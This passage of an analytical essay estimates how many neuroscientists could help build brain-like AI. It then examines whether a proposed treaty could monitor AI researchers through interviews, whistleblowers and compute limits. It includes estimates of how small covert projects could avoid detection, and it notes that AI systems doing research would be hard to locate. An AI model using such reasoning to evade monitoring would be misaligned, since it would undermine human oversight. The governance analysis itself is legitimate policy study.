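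People seem to move from technical subjects into neuroscience more often than the reverse. Fontaine and colleagues found that researchers trained in neuroscience typically wrote only a few AI papers, while those who trained in technical subjects before moving into neuroscience wrote many more. The second group may be growing, since The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) reports that a rising share of neuroscientists over the past five decades have come from mathematics and physics. It also reports that researchers think students need better training in computation, which suggests that many still finish a doctorate without much of it.

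### Neuroscientists at AI companies

Nobody appears to have counted the neuroscientists who have moved to AI companies, so the evidence consists of individual cases and impressions. *Now hiring* (Jones, 2025) describes companies stepping up their search for neuroscientists. Matthew Law, who works on post-training at OpenAI, told Jones that recruiters were turning from computer science graduates to a broader range of researchers, partly because they were running out of the usual candidates. American neuroscientists also have a reason to leave universities, because by one estimate the government had cut $323 million of their grants by June 2025.

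But a neuroscientist who joins an AI company doesn't necessarily work on brain-like AI. Jones's main example is Aldo Battista, who was at New York University studying how the brain makes subjective choices, such as what to have for dinner. He joined Meta in September 2025 and now works on the networks that recommend posts to users. Other companies want neuroscientists for their experience in working out why a complicated network behaves as it does.

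Some people have moved between the fields for much longer. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist interviewed in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, and has also held a post at Stanford. Blake Richards is closer to the kind of person Byrnes has in mind. According to NeuroAI Workshop's *2nd International Workshop on Neuro for AI & AI for Neuro* (2026), he has a doctorate in neuroscience, looks for principles of intelligence that apply to both brains and machines, and manages researchers on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team.

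### Groups trying to build brain-inspired AI

The best-documented project is at the Astera Institute, the nonprofit where Byrnes works. Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, pays for the project. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026), McCaleb announced that George was leaving Google DeepMind to run Astera's AGI research, with over $1 billion to spend over the coming decade. Astera had already committed more than $600 million over a decade to a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, who studies how the brain recognises faces and objects (Astera, 2025).

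Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that George planned to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. This is a second-hand report of a plan, so the actual number may differ. With 30 researchers, the AGI budget would come to more than $3 million per researcher per year. If Byrnes is right about compute and a training run costs about $14,000, one year's budget would pay for about 7,000 runs. In that case, money would hardly be an obstacle for Astera, but it would still need an algorithm worth running.

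George's career fits the pattern Fontaine and colleagues found. His doctorate is in electrical engineering, according to Astera. He co-founded Numenta, where he helped develop a theory of how the brain processes information. He then co-founded Vicarious, which built neuroscience-inspired models for robots until Alphabet bought it.

Flourish, a start-up run by Thomas Reardon, one of the creators of Internet Explorer, is also working on brain-inspired AI, mainly to save energy. It was raising about $500 million in May 2026, according to press reports mentioned in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). Flapping Airplanes raised $1 billion in October to train AI with less data and compute. Byrnes expects a brain-like algorithm to need less of both, but the company's founders talked to Bloomberg about rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips, so its whole staff probably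 shouldn't be counted as working on brain-like AI.

These sums show that a team with a plausible idea can get both chips and salaries, but they aren't evidence that many neuroscientists are involved. Even if thirty people at Astera were all neuroscientists, there would be one of them for every thousand members of SfN.

### A rough estimate

One can estimate how many neuroscientists could take part by starting with the whole field and narrowing it down:

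people who could take part = neuroscientists × share who build computational models × share of modellers who can train a learning algorithm at scale × share of those people with the motive and hardware

"At scale" means on between ten and 1,000 GPUs, the range over which Byrnes and his critics disagree. The table gives a low and a high value for each step, and five of the eight values are assumptions.

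| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists in the world | 30,000 (SfN members) | 300,000 (assumed) | 10 |
| Share who build models | 3% (COSYNE attendance ÷ SfN membership) | 10% (AI's share of neuroscience papers in 2019) | 3.3 |
| Share of modellers who can train at scale | 5% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 10 |
| Share of those with motive and hardware | 2% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 25 |

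The high value for the size of the field is based on the assumption that about a third of the 886,074 authors are still active. The values for training at scale are guesses, because nobody has tested that skill in neuroscientists. The range for motive and hardware is wide because both depend heavily on circumstances. Very few people would spend $1.4 million on a method that might not work, but many might spend $14,000 on one that had already worked for somebody else.

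Using all the low values gives one person, which can't be right when Google and Astera already employ several who seem to qualify. Using all the high values gives 7,500. Both totals require every guess to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the width of the combined range comes from the logarithms of the ratios in the last column:

√(1.00² + 0.52² + 1.00² + 1.40²) ≈ 2.06

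Using the middle value at each step gives about 5,200 modellers, of whom 820 can train at scale and 80 also have the motive and hardware. The combined range around that final figure is about 8 to 900. Its top is about 114 (10^2.06) times its bottom, whereas the extreme totals differ by a factor of more than 8,000.

The number of modellers, 5,200, is close to the 5,400 authors for whom AI was at least half of their work. This is somewhat reassuring, but the match is partly luck, because the two groups are defined differently and cover different periods.

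Motive and hardware together account for 46% of the uncertainty, measured by the squared terms in the sum. The size of the field and the ability to train at scale contribute 24% each, and the share who build models contributes 6%. A better census of neuroscientists would therefore improve the estimate less than knowing how much a training run would cost. This ranking depends on the assumptions, and the ability to train at scale would matter most if as few as 1% of modellers had it.

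### What would change the estimate

If someone published a working method that needed ten H100s, half of the people with the skill might try it, which would raise the middle estimate from 80 to about 410. If the method needed 1,000 GPUs and had not yet impressed anyone, 2% might try it, or 16 people. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the method to get little attention before it outdoes language models. If he is right, the number of participants would stay low for years and then jump.

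AI agents could raise the number of neuroscientists who can train models at scale. A theorist with a good idea and mediocre programming skills could leave the code to an agent, as the experts in TasteVal did. If agents let every modeller train at scale, the middle estimate would be about 520. If there were also a cheap public method, it would be 2,600.

The previous section assumed that 20,000 people or groups already had the skill to copy a brain-like method. Adding 410 neuroscientists would raise that number by 2%, and adding 2,600 would raise it by 13%. The real increase would be smaller, because some computational neuroscientists presumably publish at AI conferences and are already counted. Agents good enough to help an experimental neuroscientist who has never built a model would help a chemist or an accountant just as much, so there would then be little reason to count neuroscientists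 separately.

Brain-like algorithms would therefore widen the pool mainly by making training cheap enough for people who already know machine learning. Neuroscientists could still matter a great deal in discovering those algorithms, because even 80 people would be a large addition to a small group.

New graduates would increase this number only slowly. If 3% to 10% of the 1,345 people who earned American neuroscience PhDs in 2024 build models, the country gains about 40 to 135 modellers a year, before subtracting those who leave research.

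### What neuroscientists would add

Byrnes calls the 100,000 or so existing papers on the brain a "neuroscience overhang", which would become useful all at once once someone understood the main principle. Researchers have already described the brain in enormous detail, but nobody can tell which details matter for intelligence. Some of those details presumably exist only because cells need to stay alive and grow.

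The NeuroAI Workshop lists several features of the cortex that might improve AI models, including the balance between cells that excite their neighbours and cells that quiet them, and the complicated way a neuron's branches combine signals. Someone with a working brain-like system whose learning was unstable could look up papers on that balance. Today the same papers give an engineer very little idea of what to build.

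A machine-learning engineer could also read the papers, which weakens the case that neuroscientists would be needed. Reading 100,000 papers at an hour each would take 50 person-years, more than the 30 that Byrnes allows for all the remaining research. But he expects people to consult the papers only when they get stuck, and a language model could search them much faster. If each paper has 10,000 tokens, the whole collection is a billion tokens, a tiny amount compared with the trillions used in training.

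Knowing which papers to trust is harder. Fontaine and colleagues' collection has about 856,000 neuroscience papers, even though it leaves out those with fewer than ten citations. An experienced neuroscientist may know that a famous result came from anaesthetised animals, or that other laboratories failed to repeat it and didn't publicise the failure. This is the same kind of tacit knowledge that AI companies pay for, and it would keep an engineer from copying a feature that the brain doesn't have.

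There is also some evidence that useful ideas don't spread easily within neuroscience. Fontaine used citations to show that AI methods developed in one subfield tend to stay there. Byrnes could fairly answer that the methods are tools, not facts about the brain, and that a unifying theory would give people a reason to read outside their own subfield. Still, given this evidence, he seems optimistic about how quickly developers could put the details together.

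Neuroscientists would be hardest to replace if the necessary facts weren't in the literature, because somebody would have to measure them. Astera seems to be preparing for this. It wants brain experiments and AI work to inform each other continually, and Coinlive reports that Astera's researchers record neural activity in mice as they perform tasks and plan to study monkeys and humans later. An engineer can learn to read a paper on the visual cortex in a few weeks, but learning to record from the cortex itself takes years and requires a laboratory and permission to use animals.

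Byrnes's argument that the project could finish quickly therefore implies a small role for neuroscientists. If the existing papers contain enough detail, a few engineers with good AI tools might need only occasional advice from neuroscientists. If the papers lack that detail, the project would need many more neuroscientists and could go no faster than the animal experiments, so 30 person-years would be much too low.

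## Whether the pool is small enough to monitor

Some proposals to slow AI development would have governments monitor researchers as well as chips. Their supporters argue this is practical because few people can do frontier research. The fullest is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

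### A treaty that restricts research

The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 took, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. A well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about that size, according to MIRI's *Summary*.

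Scher and colleagues don't think limits on chips would be enough. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and someone could then train it in about a week on 16 unmonitored H100s. Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement they propose "would not be robust to" the success of approaches other than deep learning, which might need little compute from the start.

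Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. An international technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research, though work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would stay legal. The restrictions could later extend to brain-inspired AI and to connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, if either seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The inspectors who monitor AI researchers might then have to monitor some neuroscientists too.

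### The numbers behind the treaty

Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could verify these limits because "likely only thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the skills to contribute. Their notes to Article IX, which covers verification, give several counts.

| Whom they count | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | David Luan's interview |
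| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | Credit lists for six models |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | Conference attendance |
| Employees of AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Headcounts at ten companies |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | Users of Hugging Face and students of an online course |

The six credit lists contain 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues raised this to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish comparable lists, so nearly half of the estimate isn't based on counted names. Google's list for Gemini 1.5 accounts for 1,135 of the names, and some people on the lists aren't technical staff. An estimate of 5,000 is plausible for the contributor tier, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

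They describe the smaller figure, hundreds, as a common belief, but the only evidence they cite is Luan's "sub-150", so it doesn't independently support his estimate. In the follow-up paper *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) settles on tens of thousands as a reasonable overall number. That would include many people in the replicator tier who have never worked on a frontier model.

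### Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. American and Chinese officials would also interview people who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones.

Officials could also monitor these people's employment. If five pretraining specialists left their jobs in the same month and took no visible new ones, an inspector would have good reason to ask where they had gone. A version of *Article IX* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further and includes monitoring researchers' "whereabouts".

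Auditors would work inside organisations whose legal research is hard to distinguish from banned research. Scher compares the auditors to the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families. Scher also suggests paying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that interviews and whistleblower programmes were likely to work, while most of the other methods they reviewed needed years of development.

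Scher's full list has 28 measures, including search warrants and software that monitors employees' computers. He gives whistleblowers the highest priority for finding secret projects and puts polygraphs and sting operations last. The CIA requires all its staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening.

### Paying researchers to do something else

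The treaty would put many AI researchers out of work, which might tempt some of them to join a secret project. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear weapons researchers employed on peaceful projects and in contact with foreign colleagues. The center grew out of a 1991 American programme to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

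Scher and colleagues don't say how many scientists the program employed or what it cost. A similar offer to 5,000 AI researchers at $542,000 each, the average pay for top engineers at large technology companies, would cost $2.7 billion a year. For 50,000 people, it would cost $27 billion, or about 4% of what the four largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026. Giving 150 leads $20 million each would add $3 billion.

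Governments could probably pay much less, because nobody could legally offer these people $20 million for banned work. The Soviet scientists were also in a weaker position, since the state that had employed them no longer existed. Money would do little to stop a researcher who believed in the work and would do it unpaid.

### Making research public instead

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the forecast *AI 2027*, takes nearly the opposite approach to research. In July 2026 it released Plan A, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

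Both governments would audit the large computing clusters, and companies would publish almost all of their algorithms, code and experiments but keep the models' parameters secret. Regulators would try to make most progress come from additional chips instead of new algorithms, because a secret project can copy an algorithm but not a data centre.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under three arrangements. Its authors guess that about 67% would leak if companies published everything. They expect 47% to leak, mostly in people's memories, if researchers worked inside a guarded site but could go home, and 14% even if researchers could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. The authors say they aren't security experts and call these figures very rough.

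By these estimates, publication gives secret projects about 20 percentage points more than a guarded site would. In return, outsiders could check the companies' safety claims, and a company that cheated at a declared site would have to hide it from everyone who read the logs. Plan A therefore involves far less monitoring of individuals than the MIRI treaty.

Critics of the plan to control big computing clusters think free publication could ruin it. If someone published an algorithm that made superintelligence possible on modest hardware, controlling the clusters would no longer help. The critics want limits on teaching and publishing frontier methods, similar to those the United States has placed on military radar since the Second World War, with security clearances for researchers. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on the transformer, which Google published.

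Supporters of Plan A answer that companies would have less reason to race for new algorithms if competitors saw every discovery at once. They add that if only the American and Chinese governments knew a very efficient method, each could secretly run it on more chips than any private group had, and the deal might collapse. The critics agree that this would be very dangerous but think any delay is worth having. One of the plan's authors replied that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though he was open to such limits if governments had the will and could reduce the harm.

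The argument about incentives is reasonable for large companies but much weaker for academics, who already publish their discoveries and get recognition for doing so.

Plan A also tolerates a lot of hidden hardware. Its median estimate is that a Chinese project could divert the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s before the deal began, not accounting for later detection. The AI Futures Project still puts the chance that a covert project would win at less than 10%, because the project would have to both stay hidden and progress fast enough. But if a brain-like method needed 1,000 GPUs, the diverted chips could train 1,500 such systems at once, so the low estimate is reassuring only if the most important algorithms keep needing a lot of compute.

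### How many inspectors it would take

The MIRI treaty would need enough staff to interview people regularly:

inspectors = people × interviews per person each year ÷ interviews per inspector each year

Suppose each researcher has two interviews a year and each inspector conducts 200, or about four a week, which leaves time for preparation and reports.

| People monitored | Interviews a year | Inspectors |
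|---|---|---|
| 150 | 300 | 2 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 500 |

At $200,000 each, 500 inspectors would cost $100 million a year. Sending an American and a Chinese official to every interview would double the cost, which governments could still easily afford.

Following up suspicious answers would take more inspectors. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 researchers are cheating and one honest person in 20 seems evasive. Inspectors would then have to investigate about 2,500 honest people, for the same reason that a good test for rare skills at the consultancies mostly picked out people without them. Spending a month on each would occupy about 210 more inspectors for a year. The whole staff would still be smaller than that of many police forces.

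### Who would be on the list

Two inspectors could interview 150 people, but only if someone could identify them. Luan gave no names, and published credits are a poor guide. To be confident of reaching the lead tier, inspectors might have to interview all 5,000 technical staff. The workload therefore depends on how many people the inspectors can't rule out, which may be many times the number who have the skill.

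The difference would be even greater in neuroscience. Perhaps 80 neuroscientists have the skill, motive and hardware to work on a brain-like method, but inspectors couldn't pick them out in advance. Interviewing all 30,000 members of the Society for Neuroscience twice a year would take 300 inspectors and would still miss most of the field outside the United States.

Unlike outsiders trying to count researchers, governments can order companies to hand over staff lists. This would largely solve the problem of identifying current employees of known laboratories, but it would help much less with identifying academics, former employees or self-taught people.

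### Newcomers and borders

Any list would also go out of date. American universities awarded 6,030 doctorates in AI software fields in 2024 alone, more than the 5,000 people in MIRI's count of company staff. Newcomers can also get close to the frontier quickly, as DeepSeek showed. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, and many of the people on the first list would retire in that time.

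On the other hand, the treaty would slow the supply of newcomers. Universities couldn't teach banned methods, and nobody could gain experience by directing a large training run. After ten years, fewer people might know how to train a frontier language model than do now. This wouldn't apply to a method that people could practise on a few chips at home.

The newcomers may also be AI systems. Scher expects them to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. They are easy to copy and much harder to find than people. Monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors would first have to know where they were running.

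National borders are another difficulty. American and Chinese institutions employed 69% of the authors at NeurIPS in 2025. If the 50,000 researchers were distributed the same way, a treaty between those two countries would leave out about 15,500 of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, the next closest competitor would catch up in a couple of years. They expect most other countries to join, and would allow sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. Researchers could still take their knowledge abroad, and tracking their whereabouts would reveal the move but not prevent it.

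Even within the coalition, the strongest members could protect their own secret projects. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's executive council agreed unanimously. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Both countries would still have spies, and refusing an inspection would look suspicious.

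### Telling permitted work from restricted work

An inspector who finds the right person must then decide whether that person's research is legal. Scher deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposal, he acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work.

Suppose a company publishes a dataset meant to make its chatbot more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the model has also become a little smarter, although standard tests show no change. A regulator would have to decide whether the company had broken the rules, perhaps without enough detail to repeat its work.

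A rule that made researchers name the specific task they want to solve would have allowed the transformer, which first appeared as a method for machine translation. A stricter rule could ban any method that works equally well when other people apply it to a different subject, but it would have covered the transformer only after someone had tried it elsewhere and found how useful it was.

Even when everything is published, regulators can disagree about whether a breakthrough is safe. In an episode of the Plan A scenario quoted in *AI 2040*, a breakthrough lets models keep learning after release. It would be worth a lot of money, but it would also undermine safety tests done before release and help any secret project. Chinese regulators consider it safe, while American regulators find it frightening, and everybody already knows how it works by the time they discuss it.

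A theory of the cortex would be even harder to judge. It might look like ordinary neuroscience until someone turned it into a program, and Steven Byrnes expects such a program to do little of interest until it is nearly complete. A regulator would have to either restrict a lot of harmless brain research or wait until the danger was obvious, which could be too late.

### Projects too small to notice

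Byrnes doubts that existing efforts to delay AGI are helping. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the path to AGI depends on researchers who experiment with toy models, and that rules for giant data centres don't affect these researchers.

Byrnes estimates that training a brain-like system would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or 23 days on ten H100s. A run of that size would need official approval under MIRI's treaty, but no inspector would be monitoring the hardware, because ten H100s are below the treaty's limit of 16.

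Lowering the limit wouldn't necessarily help. Scher and colleagues think governments could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily but would struggle to find those with fewer than 100. Scher also cites an analysis which found that about half of the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, which he calls "effectively undetectable". He adds that today's kind of AI eventually needs bigger and more visible experiments. A brain-like method might not need them.

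When inspectors can't find the hardware, they have to rely on people talking. Suppose each member of a secret project has a fixed chance of exposing it in any year:

chance of staying secret = (1 − yearly chance of exposure per person)^(people × years)

If each person has a 5% chance each year of exposing the project, a team of 15 has a 21% chance of keeping it secret for two years. Over that time the team would do 30 person-years of work, which is what Byrnes allows for the last stretch of research. A team of 100 would have almost no chance of keeping the secret for two years. If the yearly chance per person were only 1%, the team of 15 would succeed 74% of the time and the team of 100 about 13%. Close friends who believed in the project might be even less likely to report it. Whistleblowers are therefore a much better defence against a large government programme than against a small group.

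The law would also discourage people from trying. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to 1–10% of its earlier level. If 5,000 people work on it now, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500. Fifty people could finish 30 person-years of research in about seven months if they all worked on the right problem. So a ban that delays language models for decades might hardly delay the last stage of a brain-like project.

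AI governance seems possible even if a gaming GPU is enough for general AI, though one reader of Byrnes's post concluded it would be hopeless. The toy-model researchers Byrnes describes work openly, and most of them presumably want jobs, grants and readers, so a ban on funding and publishing their work could slow them considerably before anyone discovered how to build general AI. Such a ban would be politically difficult because governments would have to restrict research that still looked harmless to almost everyone.

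### Free inquiry

Most researchers would object to a government deciding which ideas about learning they may teach or publish. The treaty's technical body could also change the definition of restricted research, so a researcher could become a suspect without changing her work.

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it as necessary, want the limits to be as narrow as possible, and cite American precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates free speech rights. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the design principle of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot.

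Another of their precedents is less encouraging. The United States used its arms-export rules to hold back private work on encryption until 1996, when it relaxed them. Many people outside government already understood the mathematical ideas being restricted, so this case is closer to AI than the early nuclear programme was.

Limits on publication also harm safety, because independent researchers can find flaws in AI systems, and in companies' arguments that the systems are safe, only if they know how the systems work. Exempting safety research would help, but a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable.

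### Privacy

Regular interviews and records of where people work would be intrusive even if most researchers never broke a rule, and tracking their whereabouts would be even more intrusive. A government could also use the same system to watch a researcher who had criticised it.

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They also argue that having no treaty is more dangerous, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and its developers can control it. For someone who doubts either, the surveillance is the more certain harm. They point out that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance, which shows that such powers are legally possible but not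 that extending them would be acceptable.

Inspectors could intrude less by concentrating on organisations, because tracking individuals reveals their private lives as well as their work. But auditors at a laboratory would miss a project in a basement, so the most intrusive measures are aimed at the projects that are hardest to find.

### Suspicion based on nationality

Monitoring could easily fall hardest on researchers of Chinese origin. About 35% of NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China. American export law already distinguishes people by nationality, because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as an export even inside the United States. An inspector with too many people to interview might also use nationality to decide whom to interview.

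Nationality would be a poor basis for choosing whom to question, since most of the Chinese-origin researchers whom Carnegie followed stayed at American institutions. Unfair treatment might also drive some people on the list to leave the country, where American inspectors couldn't reach them. Choosing people by their work and their access to chips, or at random, would be fairer and would probably catch more violations. An independent body could publish how often inspectors questioned people of each nationality.

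The treaty's own safeguards also need care. To prevent misconduct, Scher suggests that a researcher's country of origin might oversee the interviews. This would protect an American questioned by Chinese officials in California, but a Chinese dissident who had moved there would be interviewed in front of a representative of the government she had left. Letting her choose an observer from a third country would avoid this.
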